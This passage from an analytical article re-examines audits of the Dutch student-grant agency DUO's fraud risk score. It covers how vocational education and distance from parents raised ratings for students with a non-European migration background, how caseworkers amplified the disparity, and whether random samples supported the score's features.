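The disparity was larger in the top risk categories. Students with a non-European migration background were 22.0 per cent of all recipients, but 31.2 per cent of the high category and 43.5 per cent of the very-high category. (Algorithm Audit puts the high category 11.2 points above the average, apparently by mistake, since the difference is 9.2.) Most of the excess in the very-high category came from students born in the Netherlands. Children of a non-European migrant were 12.5 per cent of all recipients but 32.5 per cent of this category, while students born outside Europe were 9.5 per cent of recipients and 11 per cent of the category.

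A ratio of 2.0 is compatible with a weak link between score and origin for any one student. Nearly two-thirds of the students rated high or very high had no non-European migration background, and more than 70 per cent of the students with that background did not receive either rating. On Datta and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the association between a high rating and this background in 2014 works out at about 0.01.

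The ratio concerns ratings, not home visits. After caseworkers had picked students from the list, the ratio was 6.2. It also does not show whether misuse was more common in one group. Algorithm Audit called the process biased where a group's share at some step differed markedly from its share of all recipients, and the minister stressed that bias in this sense does not imply intent.

### Education and distance raised the group's scores, age lowered them

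Algorithm Audit's proxy analysis gives the share of students with a non-European migration background within each feature, for example among all MBO 1-2 students. The selection-rate formula needs the reverse, namely how common the feature is within each group. One can be converted into the other. Let s be the group's share among students with the feature and p its share among all recipients. The feature is then this many times as common in the group as among everyone else:

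[s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The number of students with the feature cancels out, so the percentages are enough. For the high and very-high categories together, s is 0.36 and p is 0.22, which gives 0.5625 / 0.282 = 2.0, the headline ratio. The same calculation for the 2014 features gives:

| Students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background | How many times as common as among everyone else |
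|---|---|---|
| MBO 1-2 | 63.3% | 6.1 |
| University (WO) | 13.2% | 0.5 |
| 1 m to 1 km from parents | 42-44% | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| 50 to 500 km from parents | 11.1% | 0.4 |
| Aged 25 to 50 | 43.2% | 2.7 |

Algorithm Audit gives a range of 42.1 to 44.1 per cent for the band up to 1 km because it reports 2014 and 2019 together.

Education type has the strongest link with origin, and the score applied its highest factor to MBO 1-2, where students with a non-European migration background were most over-represented. The pattern still held in 2019 among MBO students alone, when 72.1 per cent of MBO 1-2 students had this background, against 38.5 per cent in MBO 3-4. Based on these figures, about 41 per cent of MBO students with this background were in MBO 1-2, compared with about 15 per cent of other MBO students.

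Distance worked in the same direction, with the group's share falling step by step as the distance to the parents increased. Algorithm Audit named both distance and education as causes. It did not calculate how much of the 2.0 came from each, and this cannot be worked out from the percentages for single features because education and distance are related. Some news coverage presented distance as the whole explanation. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, published by the Rotterdam university's news outlet, Erasmus Magazine, attributed the doubled chance of a high-risk label to these students' tendency to live closer to their parents after moving out.

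#### Why age did not add to the disparity

Education and distance put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage in the score, but age did not. Many accounts list all three as if they had the same effect. PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak*, for example, names vocational education, a short distance and a lower age as the features that raised the score, then reports that these students scored higher on the criteria.

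The score gave more points to younger students, but students with a non-European migration background were older on average, so the age criterion tended to lower their scores. Their share of recipients was stable across the age bands from 15 to 22, slightly higher at 23 and 24, and 43.2 per cent at ages 25 to 50. Among MBO students in 2019, their share rose from 54.5 per cent at 23 and 24 to 67.6 per cent in the oldest band. They were 2.7 times as likely as other students to be in the age band with the lowest scores. An HBO student aged 18 or younger was high risk at any distance up to 10 km, while one aged 25 or older was high risk only up to 2 km, unless the correction for registration history added points.

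Holstege and colleagues still found that students aged 23 or older were more likely to have a non-European migration background after leaving out students whose distance was unknown. Those students scored 0 at any age, so they might otherwise have explained the result.

The inverse effect did not hold everywhere on the list. Holstege and colleagues found the group strongly over-represented among 15- to 18-year-olds who lived between 1 m and 1 km from their parents. For these students, the extra points for youth did go disproportionately to the group, but they rarely decided whether a student was high risk. At that distance, the rule already rated every student high or very high except university students aged 25 or older, whose score was 52 before any correction.

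According to Algorithm Audit, the inverse effect of age did not cancel out the effect of education or distance. Dropping age to make the rule fairer to younger students might therefore have increased the disparity by origin. Algorithm Audit did not calculate the ratio without age, so the size of the offset is unknown.

### What happened when features combined

The audit also covers every pair of features. These are some of the extremes for 2014:

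| Students in 2014 | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| MBO 1-2, aged 23 or 24 | 65.8% |
| MBO 1-2, 1 m to 1 km from parents | 57.5% |
| MBO 1-2, far from parents | 53.5% |
| University, aged 19 or 20 | 11.3% |
| University, 50 to 500 km from parents | 9.5% |

Education matters most in these figures. The share of students with a non-European migration background varied with distance from their parents in HBO, MBO 3-4 and university, but hardly at all in MBO 1-2. There it was 57.5 per cent among those who lived very near their parents, 53.5 per cent among those who lived far away, and similar at the distances in between.

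Among MBO 1-2 students, distance from their parents was almost unrelated to origin. An 18-year-old in MBO 1-2 scored 120 points at 500 m and 24 at 60 km, but this difference affected students of Dutch origin and students with a non-European migration background about equally. The disparity linked to MBO 1-2 arose because a much larger share of students with a non-European migration background were enrolled in it, and every known distance earned more points there than in other types of education.

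Algorithm Audit called the pattern striking but did not explain it. One possible reason, which the tables cannot test, is that basic vocational courses are available in most regions, so few students of any origin need to move far. University students often have to move unless their parents already live in a university city. A group concentrated in cities would then stand out by distance from their parents at university but not in MBO 1-2.

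The MBO 1-2 figures also show that the ratios for single features do not reliably predict the ratio for a combined rule. If the ratios had multiplied, as they did in the invented population, being in MBO 1-2 and living within 1 km would have been about 16 times (6.1 × 2.6) as common in the group as among everyone else. The published 57.5 per cent gives a ratio of only 4.8, lower than the 6.1 for MBO 1-2 alone.

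The ratio for MBO 1-2 alone is higher because it includes students with no recorded distance. Across all MBO 1-2 students, 63.3 per cent had a non-European migration background, a higher share than at either the shortest or the longest recorded distances. Students with no recorded distance had a much larger effect on the figures in 2019.

### Why the ratio for 2019 was 0.9

Algorithm Audit calculated that in 2019, students with a non-European migration background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high or very high risk. Taken at face value, this means the score no longer disadvantaged the group and slightly favoured it. The ministry's officials did not tell the minister about this figure. In a May 2024 briefing, published with Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), they wrote in a footnote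 that the 2019 data led to comparable conclusions with different numbers. That is a fair description of the checks as a whole, since the group was still over-represented among the students whom caseworkers picked, but it is not a fair description of the score.

The unknown category, in which every student scored 0, accounts for most of the change. Algorithm Audit notes that DUO more often lacked the parents' address for students born outside Europe, including refugees, whose parents may be unknown. In 2014, about 38 per cent of the recipients born outside Europe were in the unknown category, compared with 13 per cent of the children of non-European migrants and 11 per cent of everyone else.

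By 2019 most recipients were MBO students. Among them, students born outside Europe had come to outnumber the children of non-European migrants, at 27.8 per cent against 19.9 per cent. The distance was unknown for 11,260 students, more than a fifth of all recipients, and about 71 per cent of these students had a non-European migration background.

Algorithm Audit published the size of each category and the group's share in it, so readers can recompute the ratio with and without the unknown category. The counts below are rounded to hundreds, and the percentages come from the unrounded figures.

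| | 2014: non-European background | 2014: everyone else | 2019: non-European background | 2019: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high risk | 15,400 | 27,400 | 5,600 | 9,300 |
| Medium to very low risk | 26,400 | 145,500 | 6,000 | 18,100 |
| Unknown | 13,000 | 21,000 | 8,000 | 3,300 |
| High or very high, as a share of all | 28.1% | 14.1% | 28.6% | 30.2% |
| High or very high, as a share of those with a known distance | 36.9% | 15.8% | 48.3% | 33.8% |

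The ratio is 2.0 for 2014 and 0.95 for 2019 if the unknown category is included, and 2.3 and 1.4 if it is excluded. Among students whose distance was known, the group was still considerably more likely to be rated high risk in 2019.

#### How missing data hid the disparity

A group's overall selection rate is the share of the group with a known distance multiplied by the selection rate among those students. In 2019 that gave:

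- With a non-European migration background: 59% × 48% = 29%
- Everyone else: 89% × 34% = 30%

The group had a much higher rate where the rule applied, but the rule applied to far fewer of its members, so the two effects almost exactly cancelled. In 2014, however, the corresponding shares with a known distance were 76 and 89 per cent, a difference too small to offset the gap in ratings.

The result also averages two groups whose ratings differed greatly. According to Algorithm Audit, children of non-European migrants were over-represented in the top two categories in 2019, much as in 2014. Students born outside Europe were over-represented in the unknown category. The low ratings of students born abroad reduced the combined average but did not reduce the rating of a student born in Rotterdam to Moroccan parents. Monitoring that reported one ratio a year for the whole group would have raised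 no alarm in 2019.

The right choice between the two ratios depends on the question. Students with an unknown distance belong in the calculation if the question is who ended up near the top of DUO's list, because their score of 0 moved them down. There is a good case for leaving them out if the question is whether the rule rated students in comparable situations differently. The 2026 guide to fairness methods advises auditors to establish which group is in a comparable situation but is not disadvantaged, and warns that the available data may partly determine the choice. Students whose parents are dead or live on another continent cannot be living with them, so they are hardly comparable with students whose parents live nearby. Holstege and colleagues left the unknown category out of their main analysis because the rule had made no prediction for these students.

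Even without the unknown category, the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.4, plausibly because the population changed after 2015. Much of the contrast in 2014 was between MBO and university students, and by 2019 few university students were left. The score's factors for MBO 1-2 and MBO 3-4 are also close together. The rating rate for everyone else more than doubled, from 16 to 34 per cent, because the remaining recipients were mostly in the types of education that the score rated as risky. Algorithm Audit could not calculate the ratio for MBO students alone because the tables do not split the risk categories by education type.

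### What the counts leave out

The tables give the score's results for two days in the eleven and a half years that DUO used it. Algorithm Audit did not request the full recipient population for 2021 or 2022 because the pandemic had disrupted the checks. It based its headline findings on the 2014 data, which are the most representative of all types of education. The 2.0 figure is therefore exact for 1 February 2014 but only an indication for 2012 or 2013, and it should not be applied to the years after the 2015 reform.

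A snapshot also misses students who applied later in the year. Algorithm Audit found that recipients on 1 February accounted for fewer than half of the objections that followed from checks in that calendar year, so it requested separate data on objections.

People are categorised by their own birthplace or else by that of their parents, and when both parents were born abroad, the mother's country counts. The non-European category combines groups with very different histories. The largest in the population as a whole are people of Turkish, Moroccan, Indonesian, Surinamese and Dutch-Caribbean origin, according to the Dutch statistics office (CBS). The ratio may have been well above 2.0 for some of these groups and close to 1 for others, but the student-grant tables do not separate them.

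Grandchildren of migrants count as Dutch if both of their parents were born in the Netherlands. Statistics Netherlands does not keep separate figures on them, so Algorithm Audit could not examine how the score treated them. If the score rated them high risk as often as it did the children of migrants, their presence in the comparison group makes the published disparity too small. The error in the overall ratio would probably be modest. If 4 per cent of the comparison group were such grandchildren and 28 per cent of them were rated high or very high, the rate for the rest of the group would be 13.5 per cent instead of 14.1, and the ratio would be 2.1. The omission matters more for the grandchildren themselves. A student whose grandparents came from Suriname or Morocco may still face discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, but these statistics include that student in the group that the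 score did not disadvantage.

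## What caseworkers added after the score

The score only ranked students. In 2014 caseworkers, who had considerable freedom in choosing whom to check, picked about 3,180 of the 248,650 recipients. Students with a non-European migration background made up 36 per cent of those the score rated high or very high risk, but 63 per cent of those the caseworkers picked.

### How caseworkers worked through the list

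Each caseworker received the list for one region. According to Algorithm Audit's first report, the list contained each student's full name, sex, date of birth, address, type of education and school, the parents' addresses, and the score. The caseworker looked up family relationships in the population register, and the floor area and permitted use of the building in the register of addresses. How many students the caseworker picked depended on how many visits DUO had agreed with the contractor for that region.

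Caseworkers first removed students whom DUO did not want to visit. These included single parents, couples of about the same age who had registered together, and residents of student houses, care institutions and Salvation Army shelters. DUO exempted student houses after it checked 366 students in such houses in Groningen in 2013, found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties.

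They then worked down from the highest score, but could depart from the order if a living situation looked unusual. A young student who lived with relatives, for example, could move ahead of students with higher scores. The instructions also told caseworkers to pick students in the medium category or above who had registered:

- near their parents
- with a family with small children, or with elderly people who were not relatives
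- at an address that was not a home, or that was too small for its residents (the norm was 12 square metres each)
- more than an hour and a half from their school, without an internship to explain it
- in a household with an odd composition, such as one young person and several single older people in a small home.

None of these criteria refers to origin, but they can be proxies, like the score's features. PwC notes that among students who leave home, those with Turkish-Dutch or Moroccan-Dutch parents live much closer to their parents on average than those without a migration background. It also notes that students without a migration background are over-represented in student houses, where residents usually interview candidates for a vacant room, which can encourage discrimination. A student who failed to get such a room and moved in with an aunt would be in a group that the instructions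 singled out instead of one that DUO exempted.

### Distance counted twice

The score already gave the most points to students who lived near their parents, and the instructions then told caseworkers to look for the same thing. Algorithm Audit compared the two steps for 2014. The average recipient scored 28.2 points and had a 1.3 per cent chance of being selected for a visit.

| Distance to parents | Average score | Compared with all recipients | Chance of selection | Compared with all recipients |
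|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km (same postcode) | 104 | 3.7 times | 10.8% | 8.3 times |
| 1 m to 1 km | 86 | 3.0 times | 8.9% | 6.8 times |
| 1 to 2 km | 75 | 2.7 times | 4.6% | 3.5 times |

The foundation concluded that caseworkers had overreacted to short distances, probably because of the instructions, and recommended that DUO never use the same criterion in two steps.

The comparison is weaker evidence of double counting than the instructions, which explicitly give registration near the parents as a reason to pick someone from the list. The chance of selection could have risen far more steeply than the score even if caseworkers had added nothing of their own. About 16,700 students were in the very-high category, so caseworkers who strictly followed the list could have filled all 3,180 places without reaching the high category.

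### Selection by origin

The statistics that Algorithm Audit received in May 2024 made it possible to compare caseworkers' choices by origin. In 2014 they picked about 3.7 per cent of the recipients with a non-European migration background and 0.6 per cent of everyone else. Algorithm Audit puts the ratio at 6.2, comparing the group only with students of Dutch origin. It also calculated the ratio separately for students whom the score had rated similarly:

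| Students | Picked in 2014 | Ratio in 2014 | Picked in 2019 | Ratio in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 3,180 | 6.2 | 940 | 3.6 |
| High or very high risk | 2,400 | 5.5 | 840 | 3.6 |
| Medium to very low risk ("low") | 640 | 1.8 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Unknown risk | 140 | 2.3 | 40 | 1.0 |

Algorithm Audit's addendum gives a total of 2,810 students selected in 2014, but its own breakdown by risk category adds up to 3,180. The difference is probably the students with no known outcome, for example because nobody was home or the resident refused the visit. The foundation's first report counts 375 of them among 3,179 selected students. The larger total is therefore the right one for selection and the smaller one for the results of visits. For 2019 the totals are 940 and 740, for the same reason. The choice of total hardly affects the 2014 ratio, because the group's share is about 63 per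 cent in both.

The 2019 ratio of 4.2 for low-risk students is based on rounded counts of about 60 people, so it is not enough to conclude that caseworkers had become stricter with low-risk students from this group.

#### How much of the disparity came from the caseworkers

The counts can be used to estimate roughly what would have happened if caseworkers had picked students at the same rate regardless of origin within each of the three risk groups in the table. About 1,020 of the 3,180 students they picked in 2014 would have had a non-European migration background, instead of about 2,020. Overall, these students would have been picked at 1.7 times the rate of everyone else, instead of 6.1 times. In 2019 the ratio would have been about 1.0, because the score as a whole no longer rated the group high risk more often than others. The actual ratio was about 3.3.

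Some of the extra selections could be due to the score. The high-risk group runs from 60 to 180 points, and caseworkers started at the top, where students with a non-European migration background were more common. But these students made up only 43.5 per cent of the very-high category, compared with 73.9 per cent of the high-risk students whom caseworkers picked. They made up 57.5 per cent of MBO 1-2 students living within 1 km of their parents, a group near the top of any list. The caseworkers' choices almost certainly depended on something beyond the score and its three features.

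The exemption for student houses cannot explain the gap by itself. Among high-risk students, caseworkers picked 11.5 per cent of the group and 2.3 per cent of the others. To produce this fivefold gap alone, the exemption would have had to remove four out of five of the other high-risk students and nobody from the group. That is hard to believe, because those students mostly lived within a few kilometres of their parents. The rest of the gap must come from the other instructions, the caseworkers' own judgement, or both.

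### What PwC found, and why nobody established individual bias

PwC reached a similar conclusion about the manual step with much cruder data. It compared students in neighbourhoods where at least 40 per cent of residents had a migration background, who made up about a quarter of recipients, with all other students. It then applied the four-fifths rule, used by US government agencies since 1978, which treats a selection step as suspect if one group's chance of selection is less than 80 per cent of the other's. The caseworkers' desk selection failed this test consistently in the years examined, while the score failed it only in some years. Neighbourhood cut-offs between 30 and 50 per cent gave the same results.

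PwC reported that a small number of employees did the desk research, chose the students and decided whether to withdraw a grant. Colleagues checked each other's work on complicated cases, but DUO had no standard second check. PwC could not reproduce the selections and found no safeguards to ensure they were objective. The annual reports to the ministry dealt mainly with money, so they would not have revealed a skewed selection.

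A document from February 2010, before the system was in use, warned that the selection consisted mainly of MBO students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A handover document of 2 June 2010 listed as a risk that misuse seemed more common in minority groups, giving students of Moroccan descent as an example. These sentences were missing from the version circulated for a meeting on 28 June, and the ministry's progress reports to parliament did not mention the matter. In 2013, the team's notes recorded "a certain bias" in the external inspectors' reports.

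None of this establishes that a particular caseworker treated students differently because of their origin. Algorithm Audit found no indication of it, but did not investigate how the disparity in manual selection arose. The instructions could have produced at least part of the disparity even if every caseworker had applied them without prejudice. But caseworkers saw each student's name, and there is no uniform protocol against which to compare their choices. Interviewees told PwC that one reason for continuing to search among the minority group was that doing so had a desirable deterrent effect. PwC found no written instruction for staff to do this.

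A proper test would compare students who were alike on every criterion in the instructions, such as living with relatives or in a small home, and see whether origin still made a difference. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the Statistics Netherlands tables do not include these criteria. Algorithm Audit suggested that future checks hide students' names and show caseworkers only the relevant details.

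After the new figures came out, the education minister acknowledged that human involvement does not necessarily correct an algorithm's bias and had amplified it in this case. He was replying to a member of parliament, and his answer is printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Soepboer (Nieuw Sociaal Contract) aan de Minister* (2024).

### What the ratio of 3.0 measures

Algorithm Audit's best-known figure on home visits is that students with a non-European migration background were 3.0 times as likely to receive an "unjustified" one. Algorithm Audit calls a visit unjustified if it did not lead to a finding of misuse. DUO may still have had a good reason to visit, and the visit may have missed misuse. The ministry's May 2024 briefing to the minister worded the figure more loosely.

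The ratio compares shares of all recipients, most of whom never received a visit. In 2014, 1,570 visits found no misuse, and 45.5 per cent of the students concerned had a non-European migration background. (One passage of the addendum has 40.5 per cent, but only 45.5 reproduces the ratio.) The calculation is:

- With a non-European migration background: about 714 of 54,700 recipients, or 1.3 per cent.
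- Everyone else: about 856 of 193,900 recipients, or 0.44 per cent.

This gives 3.0. The same calculation for 2019 gives about 2.3.

The figure of 3.0 measures how unequally visits fell on students who, as far as DUO could tell, had done nothing wrong. It does not mean that a visit to a student in this group was three times as likely to find nothing. Among the students visited, DUO recorded no misuse for 40 per cent of those in the group and 83 per cent of the others. Both results are possible because the group received so many more visits.

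### Why more checks produce more recorded misuse

An agency can record misuse only among the people it checks. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students have the same rate of misuse, 3 per cent, and the agency checks 600 students at random in group A and 100 in group B. If every check is accurate, it will record about 18 cases in group A and 3 in group B, a sixfold difference despite the equal rates. Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect.

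In 2014, 86.3 per cent of the 1,240 students for whom DUO recorded misuse had a non-European migration background. DUO recorded misuse for about 2 per cent of all recipients with that background and 0.09 per cent of other recipients, a ratio of 22. In 2019, the share was 75.8 per cent and the ratio was about 5.

Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of recorded cases in this group mostly to excessive checks. For 2014, unequal selection accounts for a factor of about 6. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the results of the visits, since DUO recorded misuse after 60 per cent of those to the group and 17 per cent of those to others. There are several possible reasons for this:

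- Misuse may have been more common among the students in this group whom caseworkers picked.
- Caseworkers may have picked the other students on weaker grounds. About 41 per cent of the others came from the medium to very-low categories, compared with 8 per cent of the group.
- Inspectors or DUO may have judged similar evidence more harshly, as the team's note from 2013 suggests.

The records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. PwC had found that students from neighbourhoods with many migrants were not disproportionately likely to lose the grant after a visit. After the analysis based on the students' own origin, the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the distortion seemed to extend to the home visits.

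DUO's files therefore do not show whether students with a non-European migration background misused the grant more often than other students, and they cannot justify having checked them more. Algorithm Audit considered the random samples, in which DUO picked students without using the score or caseworkers' judgement, too small to settle the question.

PwC also warned that the manual step could be self-confirming. The undocumented choice of 934 students had created the same risk for the score's weights.

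### Objections and the lawyers' survey

A student who disagreed with a finding of misuse could first lodge an objection with DUO itself and then appeal to a court. The figures by origin cover objections, and for each of four calendar years Algorithm Audit found that most objectors had a non-European migration background:

| Year | Objectors | With a non-European migration background | Of whom children of a non-European migrant (as a share of all objectors) |
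|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,290 | 85.2% | 70.3% |
| 2019 | 280 | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| 2021 | 200 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 2022 | 230 | 82.6% | 60.9% |

The lawyers' survey gave a higher figure, 367 of 376 clients, or 97.6 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lawyers surveyed only their own clients and counted any migration background, including a European one. Algorithm Audit still considered the official figures broad confirmation of what the journalists had reported.

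Neither figure shows that these students were more inclined to object. In 2014 they made up 85.2 per cent of objectors and 86.3 per cent of students with recorded misuse. Most objectors came from this group because most of the students DUO had accused came from it.

Objections succeeded equally often for all groups, and Algorithm Audit found no bias in the procedure. This is reassuring about how DUO handled objections, but it provides little evidence about the earlier steps, because an objection concerned the finding of misuse and a student could lose it even if the selection had been unfair. In the later years there were also too few other objectors (about 40 in 2021) to detect anything but a large difference.

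The objections might have alerted DUO to the pattern much earlier. But students could submit them only in writing, and PwC found that DUO did not digitise them, so anyone looking for patterns had to go through the files by hand. DUO did this after the 2023 news reports and found two cases in eleven years that raised concerns about profiling or the way it selected students.

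## Whether age, distance and education type predicted misuse

The score treated being young, living near one's parents and being in vocational education as signs of misuse. Algorithm Audit broke down the results of the 2014 and 2019 checks by feature and found that DUO had detected more misuse among students with these features. This seems to support the score, but the results cover only students whom DUO's caseworkers had picked, partly because of the same features.

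### Why DUO's files cannot answer the question

Caseworkers picked only 3,179 students for checks in 2014, and nobody knows how many of the other 245,470 recipients were misusing the grant. If the true share was 3.6 per cent, as a random sample from the same year indicates, about 9,000 recipients were misusing it, and DUO recorded 1,238 of them, or about one in seven.

The hit rate for each feature, the share of checks that found misuse, is no better as evidence. A student who lived 100 km from their parents had a low score and usually got a visit only if something else in the file looked odd, so the few who were visited are a poor guide to the rest. Algorithm Audit took the very low scores of students with recorded misuse who lived far from their parents as a sign that the profile did not work optimally. That comparison has the same weakness, because caseworkers had picked these students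 despite their scores.

When recipients are picked for checks at random, the rate of misuse found in each group is an estimate of the rate among all recipients in that group. DUO and the government's audit service drew random samples in 2014 and 2017 to estimate how much money the state was losing, not to test the score. The 2014 sample came from 268,030 recipients in all types of education, and the 2017 sample from 45,025 MBO students.

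Algorithm Audit received files on 387 students for 2014, of whom 14 (3.6 per cent) were misusing the grant, and 293 students for 2017, of whom 11 (3.8 per cent) were misusing it. DUO's own reports on the samples give slightly different numbers of students, and Algorithm Audit could not explain why.

With so few cases, even the overall rates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard range of true rates that fit the result, is 2.0 to 6.0 per cent for 2014 and 1.9 to 6.6 per cent for 2017. That was precise enough for a rough estimate of the losses, which DUO put at €3.75 million a year for MBO students in 2017. The uncertainty becomes a serious problem when the 14 or 11 cases are divided among four types of education, five age bands or nine distance bands.

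### How the auditors tested the features

Algorithm Audit compared the categories of each feature in pairs. For two groups A and B with misuse rates pA and pB, it used a one-sided Z-test:

Z = (pA − pB) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB) )

Here nA and nB are the numbers of students in groups A and B, and p is the misuse rate in the two groups combined. The difference counts as statistically significant if Z is above 1.645, which means that a difference at least this large in favour of A would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the true rates were equal. The Z-test is unreliable for small numbers, so the foundation also ran Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the counts.

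The tests were one-sided because the score gave higher weights to groups assumed to misuse the grant more often. They could show that the group with the higher weight misused the grant more often, but not that it did so less often.

### Age

In the 2014 sample, younger students misused the grant less often than older ones, although they had higher risk scores. None of the 24 students aged 15 to 18 and 1 of the 115 aged 19 or 20 were misusing it, compared with 8 of 149 aged 21 or 22, 3 of 62 aged 23 or 24, and 2 of 37 older students. The 2017 sample fitted the score better, with misuse by 2 of 24 students aged 15 to 18, 5 of 105 aged 19 or 20, 1 of 76 aged 21 or 22, 2 of 43 aged 23 or 24, and 1 of 45 older students.

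The only significant difference Algorithm Audit found was in 2017, between students aged 15 to 18 and those aged 21 or 22. It considered this signal too inconsistent to base a risk profile on. The result rests on two cases against one, and Fisher's test on the same counts gives a probability of 14 per cent, far above the 5 per cent limit. Comparing five age bands with one another also takes ten tests per sample, or twenty in all, so about one should come out significant at the 5 per cent limit even if age has no effect.

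The 2014 difference between 21- and 22-year-olds and 19- and 20-year-olds is statistically stronger, but the older group had the higher misuse rate, which is the opposite of what the score assumes. A one-sided test in that direction gives a p-value of about 2 per cent with the Z-test and 4 per cent with Fisher's. This doesn't show that older students misused the grant more in general, since picking the most striking pair after seeing the data often produces such a result by chance. But the samples don't support giving younger students extra points.

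### Education type

The samples contained these numbers of students and cases:

| Sample | Type of education | Misuse found | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MBO 1-2 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 0 to 32% |
| 2014 | MBO 3-4 | 4 of 53 | 7.5% | 2 to 18% |
| 2014 | HBO | 5 of 150 | 3.3% | 1 to 8% |
| 2014 | WO | 4 of 169 | 2.4% | 1 to 6% |
| 2017 | MBO 1-2 | 4 of 53 | 7.5% | 2 to 18% |
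| 2017 | MBO 3-4 | 7 of 240 | 2.9% | 1 to 6% |

Algorithm Audit found one significant difference, between MBO 3-4 and university students in 2014 (Z = 0.0518 / 0.0293 = 1.77, a probability of 3.9 per cent). In 2017 the difference between the two MBO groups was not significant. It concluded that the samples did not justify distinguishing between types of education, although a larger sample might.

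The results for the two years differ less than they seem to. The 2014 difference was barely significant, and the 2017 difference narrowly missed the significance limit, with a probability of 5.4 per cent. The foundation reports that Fisher's test confirmed its findings, but on the published counts that test gives 9.5 per cent for the 2014 pair, which is above the limit. The two samples are compatible with a real link between education and misuse in both years, and also with no link in either year.

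#### How large a sample would have been needed

Suppose that misuse is twice as common in one type of education as in another, 6 per cent against 3. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with the foundation's one-sided test, an auditor needs this many students in each group, where p is the average of the two rates:

n = [1.645 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))]² / (pA − pB)²

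Detecting a doubling in the misuse rate from 3% to 6% would take about 590 students per group. The 2017 sample had 53 students in MBO 1-2, which gave it only about a three in ten chance of detecting one, and the 2014 sample had 15.

Because some groups are small, a simple random sample must be large to include enough people from each. To compare MBO 1-2 with university students using such a sample in 2014, DUO would have had to check about 7,400 recipients. Drawing at random within each type of education would have required only about 1,200 checks to compare two types. DUO could have carried out such a test, since this is a twentieth of the home visits it made between 2012 and 2022.

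### Distance

Distance had the greatest influence on the score, and it also has the strongest support in the 2014 sample. That support disappears in 2017:

| Distance to parents | Misuse found in 2014 | Misuse found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km (same postcode) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 m to 1 km | 5 of 21 (23.8%) | 0 of 24 |
| 1 to 2 km | 0 of 11 | 0 of 24 |
| 2 to 5 km | 5 of 31 (16.1%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
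| 5 to 10 km | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 1 of 29 (3.4%) |
| 10 to 20 km | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) |
| 20 to 50 km | 1 of 58 (1.7%) | 1 of 28 (3.6%) |
| 50 to 500 km | 0 of 137 | 1 of 45 (2.2%) |
| Unknown | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 3 of 61 (4.9%) |

For 2014, Algorithm Audit found significantly more misuse in the bands from 1 m to 1 km and from 2 to 5 km, and significantly less beyond 50 km. These results are much more robust than those for age and education. If misuse were equally common within 1 km and beyond 50 km, the chance of finding all five cases among the 21 students in the nearer group and none among the 137 in the farther group would be about 1 in 38,000. The difference is unlikely to be a coincidence, even after allowing for the roughly one hundred comparisons in the study.

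The samples do not support the finer distance steps in the scoring table. The rule gave the most points to students who shared a postcode with their parents, but the two samples contain only 12 such students and no misuse among them, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 26 per cent. Students 1 to 2 km away also had no cases, but there is no reason to think they were less risky than students 2 to 5 km away. The samples support only a rough division at 5 km. In 2014, misuse occurred among 10 of the 71 students who lived within 5 km of their parents and among 3 of the 250 who were known to live farther away.

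In 2017 the same division gives a misuse rate of 1 of 92 among students who lived closer and 7 of 140 among those who lived farther away. None of the differences between distance bands was significant. The management summary of the foundation's report calls the link with distance consistent, but the report's 2017 figures contradict this.

The foundation's likely explanation is that the 2017 sample included only MBO students. It found that the significant differences also disappeared among the MBO students in the 2014 sample, so distance seemed to predict misuse only in HBO and WO. The 2014 check adds little, because it covers just 68 students and 5 cases, too few for almost any difference to be significant. The 2017 sample is better evidence, because the 2014 rate of 14 per cent would have produced about 13 cases among the 92 MBO students who lived within 5 km, and there was only 1.

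The checks may also have changed behaviour. The criteria were public, so some students living near their parents may have stopped misusing the grant. The samples cannot distinguish this from a lasting difference between types of education. Either way, the 2017 sample contains no evidence that living close to their parents made misuse more likely among MBO students, who were most of the recipients in the score's later years.

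### Six risk categories or two

The same samples can test the finished score:

| Risk category | Misuse found in 2014 | Misuse found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2 of 20 (10.0%) | 2 of 59 (3.4%) |
| High | 5 of 29 (17.2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Medium | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 2 of 29 (6.9%) |
| Low | 0 of 106 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| Very low | 1 of 125 (0.8%) | 2 of 49 (4.1%) |
| Unknown | 1 of 69 (1.4%) | 3 of 44 (6.8%) |

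In 2014 the misuse rate was 14.3 per cent in the top two categories combined and 2.1 per cent in the other four, a significant difference. Algorithm Audit concluded that the statistics supported dividing HBO and WO students into high and low risk, but did not show that six categories were better than two.

The foundation also wrote that the individual categories did not differ significantly from one another. The published counts contradict this for medium and low risk. They show misuse by 5 of 38 medium-risk students and none of 106 low-risk students, a difference that would arise by chance about 0.1 per cent of the time if the two groups had the same misuse rate. The sample therefore supports two categories, but with the boundary at 40 points instead of 60. DUO missed this in 2014 because it looked at the four lowest categories as a whole. It concluded that it was right to give them less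 attention, although medium-risk students had about the same misuse rate as those above them.

The 2014 file may not be a purely random sample. About 17 per cent of all recipients were in the top two categories that February, but only 13 per cent of the sample were. Chance would produce a shortfall that large about one time in a hundred. DUO drew an additional sample from the four lowest categories that year, and some of those students may have ended up in the same file. Weighting the categories by their real size raises the overall misuse rate from 3.6 to about 4.2 per cent, a change well within the margin of error.

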